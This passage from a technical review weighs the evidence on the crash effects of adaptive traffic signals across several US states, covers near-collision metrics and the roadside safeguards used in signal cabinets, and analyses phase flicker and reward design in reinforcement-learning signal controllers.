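The Florida study has the strongest design of FHWA's three. Its comparison group was 42 junctions that received the same system in 2017, so both groups were places where an authority wanted adaptive control. The 95% interval for all crashes runs from 0.92 to 1.17, which excludes a reduction at these junctions as large as Virginia's 17%, even though both states used the same product. The effect probably depends on the road and on the timings that the system replaces, which in Virginia were three to five years old.

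The two Virginia studies differ on which crashes became rarer. Fontaine and colleagues found no significant change in injury crashes and attributed the whole reduction to property-damage-only crashes. FHWA found 36% fewer injury crashes and no reduction in property-damage-only crashes. FHWA had no comparison group in Virginia. It fitted a time trend with a step at installation, and for 50 of the 68 junctions it had only one year of data after that step. Any other statewide change in 2012 or 2013, including in how police recorded injuries, would look like an effect of the signals.

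Fontaine and colleagues' result has a related weakness because their method adjusts for traffic volume but not for a general decline in crashes per vehicle. In FHWA's model, Virginia's underlying trend is about −1.3% a year, although this estimate is not statistically significant. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are about three years apart, so such a trend would explain about 4 of the 17 percentage points.

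The 44% fall in rear-end crashes in Texas is even more doubtful. FHWA's model assumes that these crashes would otherwise have kept rising by 16% a year. In the model, with the same traffic, they return to their earlier level by the third year after installation, so the long-term benefit depends entirely on that assumed growth, which is based on only two years of data from before installation. Texas also recorded 12% of crashes at the study junctions as rear-end, compared with 56% in Florida.

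In Pennsylvania, the estimates became less favourable as researchers studied more junctions. FHWA cites a 2016 study of 41 junctions that found 34% fewer crashes and 45% fewer injury crashes. Tang and colleagues found no significant change of any kind, and the effect did not vary from year to year after installation. *Updated CMFs for Adaptive Traffic Signals in Pennsylvania* (Gayah and Donnell, 2022) later estimated a crash modification factor of 1.04 for all crashes. The choice of statistical method does not seem to explain the lack of benefit. *Comparison of safety effect estimates from propensity scores-potential outcomes framework* reports no significant difference between empirical Bayes factors and those from another method, using data from 338 Pennsylvania junctions.

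### Large reductions in South Carolina

*Adaptive Signal System Safety Impacts* (Chowdhury, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) reports the most favourable results. It covers 109 junctions on 11 South Carolina roads that use an adaptive system called SynchroGreen. Total crashes fell significantly on six of the roads, by 32% to 61%, and injury crashes fell significantly on eight. On one road, injury crashes rose by an estimated 16%, but the interval around that estimate runs from a 16% fall to a 56% rise.

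Chowdhury and colleagues used a full Bayes model, which estimates the crash predictions and the effect of the signals together, so the final result includes the uncertainty in the predictions. To check their candidate models, they treated 24 junctions without adaptive control as if they had received it in 2015, then looked for the model whose estimate was closest to no effect.

Some of the reductions still seem too large to come from signal timing alone. On one road with five signals, angle crashes fell by 92%. Some junctions in the study also received flashing yellow arrows for left turns, which could affect angle crashes. The researchers left the arrows out of the model after finding no significant effect, but a test across all the sites could miss a strong effect on one road.

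### Angle and rear-end crashes

Crash records give little support to the idea, often held by engineers, that adaptive control prevents rear-end crashes by reducing stops. In Virginia, the average number of main-road stops fell on 12 of the 13 roads with InSync, but FHWA's rear-end factor there is 1.02. The factors in Florida and Pennsylvania are also close to 1. In South Carolina, the estimates rose on four roads, but none of the increases was significant.

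Fontaine and colleagues found crash factors ranging from 0.52 to 1.38 for individual roads, and the correlations between these factors and the roads' changes in stops and speed were all below 0.2. A city therefore cannot assume that a controller that smooths traffic also makes the junction safer.

Angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, are potentially more worrying. They fell in FHWA's Virginia study but rose by 24% in Florida and 14% in Pennsylvania. In an empirical Bayes analysis of the Florida data, the increase was 21% and statistically significant. The 24% estimate came from the full Bayes analysis, and its 95% interval ran from 5% fewer crashes to 61% more. FHWA concludes that there is no evidence of a change. It would be better to call the question unresolved, since most of that interval corresponds to an increase in crashes.

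### Counting near-collisions

A similar study of a learned controller would need more junctions than most trials have. VivaCity's largest single agent in Salford, for example, controlled five. The Virginia junctions averaged 7.4 crashes a year each before InSync. At that rate, five junctions would have 37 crashes a year, and chance alone would typically move the total by about six, or 16%. Researchers would need three or four years of data for a 50% chance of detecting a 17% reduction, even if they knew the expected number of crashes exactly.

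Near-collisions are much more common, so researchers can count them over days instead of years. The usual measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. FHWA describes a study at two junctions in Surrey, Canada, where a program extracted near-collisions from video and scored the severity of each as

severity = exp[−½ × (time to collision / reaction time)²]

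The severity index is 0.92 for a time to collision of 1 second and 0.28 for 4 seconds, assuming a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. After adaptive control began, near-collisions became 16% to 69% more frequent, depending on the road, and the severity index rose by 15% to 61%. Travel times also increased. An adaptive system can therefore worsen both traffic flow and safety margins, though two junctions are too few to generalize from.

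Researchers can make the same measurement in simulation without waiting for a street trial. In simulations of two Utah roads, SCATS produced fewer total and rear-end near-collisions than conventional control, but more between crossing vehicles and between vehicles changing lanes. In another simulation study that FHWA reviews, cycle length affected the number of near-collisions more than any other timing setting.

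Researchers can score a learned controller in the same way, or put near-collisions in its reward, because the simulator tracks every vehicle. But the score is only as realistic as the simulated drivers. Standard car-following models are designed to keep vehicles from hitting one another, and their drivers do not look at phones or misjudge a yellow light. Simulated rear-end conflicts fell in Utah, but crash records from Virginia, Florida and Pennsylvania show no clear matching drop. Near-collision scores can help find a dangerous design early, but a 20% lower score does not imply 20% fewer crashes.

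Data from real signals may become a better guide. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) looks for links between crashes and measures that modern signals can record automatically. These include the number of vehicles that arrive on yellow or red and the number of split failures, which are greens that end before all the waiting vehicles get through. A city could record the same measures from the first day it runs a learned controller.

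### Safeguards in the signal cabinet

Several safeguards work the same way whatever program chooses the timings. The controller in the roadside cabinet times the minimum greens and clearance intervals itself, so a command for an immediate change takes effect only after they have run. The conflict monitor checks the voltages on the wires to the lamps, and engineers program it with the movements that may have green together. If it detects a forbidden combination for more than about half a second, it disconnects the controller and makes the lights flash until a technician resets it. Drivers then treat the junction much like one with stop signs. Because the monitor checks these voltages rather than the controller's commands, it also catches wiring faults and controller errors.

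Other safeguards deal with missing data. If a remote program stops responding, the local controller can return to a stored plan for that time of day or to ordinary actuated control. If a detector fails, the controller can assume that a vehicle is always waiting there, which wastes some green time but keeps vehicles from getting stuck at a red light.

*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes checks that a research team added itself. The team's algorithm, which used a traffic model and was not learned, ran four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021. It could change only the splits. Before new timings were sent from the cloud, a program checked that the signal controllers would accept them. The team recorded the old timings beforehand and restored them afterwards, and the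 researchers and city engineers watched the junctions on camera throughout. One camera view was used only to check that queues did not reach the motorway.

Some approaches in Chattanooga had no good detector, so the team assumed a constant level of congestion based on past observations. That is reasonable for a supervised two-hour test, but over a longer period the assumption could become wrong without setting off an alarm. Automatic fallback can also miss errors, because it works only when the equipment detects a fault. A broken detector that reports an empty lane may go unnoticed, and in Hu and colleagues' simulations such readings made some learned controllers perform worse than a fixed plan.

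### Harm without conflicting greens

A conflict monitor does not trip if the main road stays green for an hour, because no two greens conflict. The Manchester agent that left simulated pedestrians waiting for an average of 850 seconds would not have triggered one either. Preventing these long waits requires another rule, such as a maximum time between greens for every movement and crossing. Guards outside the policy, like those on Interstate 24 or the logic unit in Lemgo, could enforce this limit.

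Conventional adaptive systems can also lengthen waits on side streets. In Virginia, side-street delay often rose by 5 to 10 seconds per vehicle. On Braddock Road, which was already over capacity, travel times on the main road rose as well, and the regional office removed the system after about seven months. As with the left turns with little traffic in Kwesiga and colleagues' tests, the average can improve while results get worse for a small group.

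The safeguards also do not limit how often drivers face a yellow light. A driver roughly 2.5 to 5.5 seconds from the stop line when the yellow appears may either brake or continue, and a rear-end crash can follow if the driver behind expects the opposite. If 600 vehicles an hour approach at random intervals, an average of 0.5 vehicles are in this range at any moment. A signal with a 90-second cycle ends their green 40 times an hour, so about 20 drivers an hour are in this range when the yellow appears. A 45-second cycle raises that to about 40, even if every yellow has the correct length.

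Ordinary actuated control reduces the problem by waiting for a gap in traffic before it ends a green. Nothing leads a learned policy to do this unless its reward or rules encourage it. Many of the policies described earlier decide at fixed intervals of 5 or 10 seconds, so they may end a green just as a group of vehicles reaches the zone.

### Phase flicker

Small fluctuations in traffic can also make a controller change phase too often. Suppose a controller gives green to whichever of two streets has the longer queue, with a minimum green of 5 seconds and 5 seconds lost at each change. Six cars are waiting on each street when one more arrives on the side street. The controller switches and releases two or three cars, which leaves the main street with the longer queue, so the controller switches back. If this continues, the junction spends half its time changing phase. Every green meets the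 minimum and every clearance interval is correct, so none of the cabinet's safeguards prevents this.

A controller can reduce oscillation by changing the signal only when there is a clear advantage, as some versions of max pressure do, or by smoothing its measurements. In Chattanooga, Wang, Severino and colleagues smoothed traffic data by averaging it over five minutes, and waited four minutes between updates. Averaging slows the response to changes in traffic. If arrivals double from 10 to 20 vehicles a minute, the five-minute average is only 14 after two minutes.

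Velasquez Ortiz, Lárraga Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection*, instead put a penalty for phase changes, which they call flickers, in the reward. They trained agents in SUMO with traffic data from a junction in Aguascalientes, Mexico. The reward is

r = −(1/p) × Q/5,000 − F/100

where Q is the queue measure, F is the number of phase changes and p is the probability that the policy gave to the action it chose. Changing phase when no vehicles are present costs a further 0.2. The table gives average results for six of the eight controllers they compared. The queue figures are too large to be the number of cars waiting at one moment, so they are probably totals over time.

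| Controller | Phase changes (scaled) | Queue measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the flicker penalty | 5.0 | 2,497 |
| Longest queue first | 8.0 | 3,970 |
| SABA, a method with independent agents | 9.0 | 3,572 |
| Fixed time | 20.7 | 4,118 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 21.9 | 4,342 |
| Self-organising rule | 0.001 | 4,723 |

The agents with the penalty changed phase less than a quarter as often as ordinary Q-learning and had a queue measure 30% lower than the next best controller. However, the paper's graphs give different values for some of these results. The paper also reports waiting times, but they are exactly half the queue measure for every controller, so they are not separate evidence.

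The experiment compares whole controllers, not the same agents with and without the flicker penalty, so it does not show that this penalty caused the improvement. The queue penalty may matter more. When Q is 2,500, the queue penalty is 2 for an action with a probability of 0.25 and 1 for an action with a probability of 0.5, a difference as large as the penalty for 100 phase changes. The reward therefore pushes the agents strongly towards actions they are already likely to choose, which could reduce switching by itself.

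The number of phase changes is also a poor measure of switching stability. A fixed plan has a high count although its changes are regular and predictable. The self-organising rule has almost no phase changes but the largest queue measure in the table. Velasquez Ortiz and colleagues calculate a separate "system stability" score, which is one minus the ratio of the phase-change count's standard deviation to its average. Ordinary Q-learning scores about 0.95 and their own agents 0.83, because a controller that switches too much still gets a high score if it does so consistently.

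A more useful count would include only needless signal changes, such as a green that ends while vehicles are still arriving and then returns within a few seconds. Researchers could count these from the signal records of any simulation or street trial. They would also need to report the longest wait for each movement, since an agent can avoid needless changes by leaving a side street on red.
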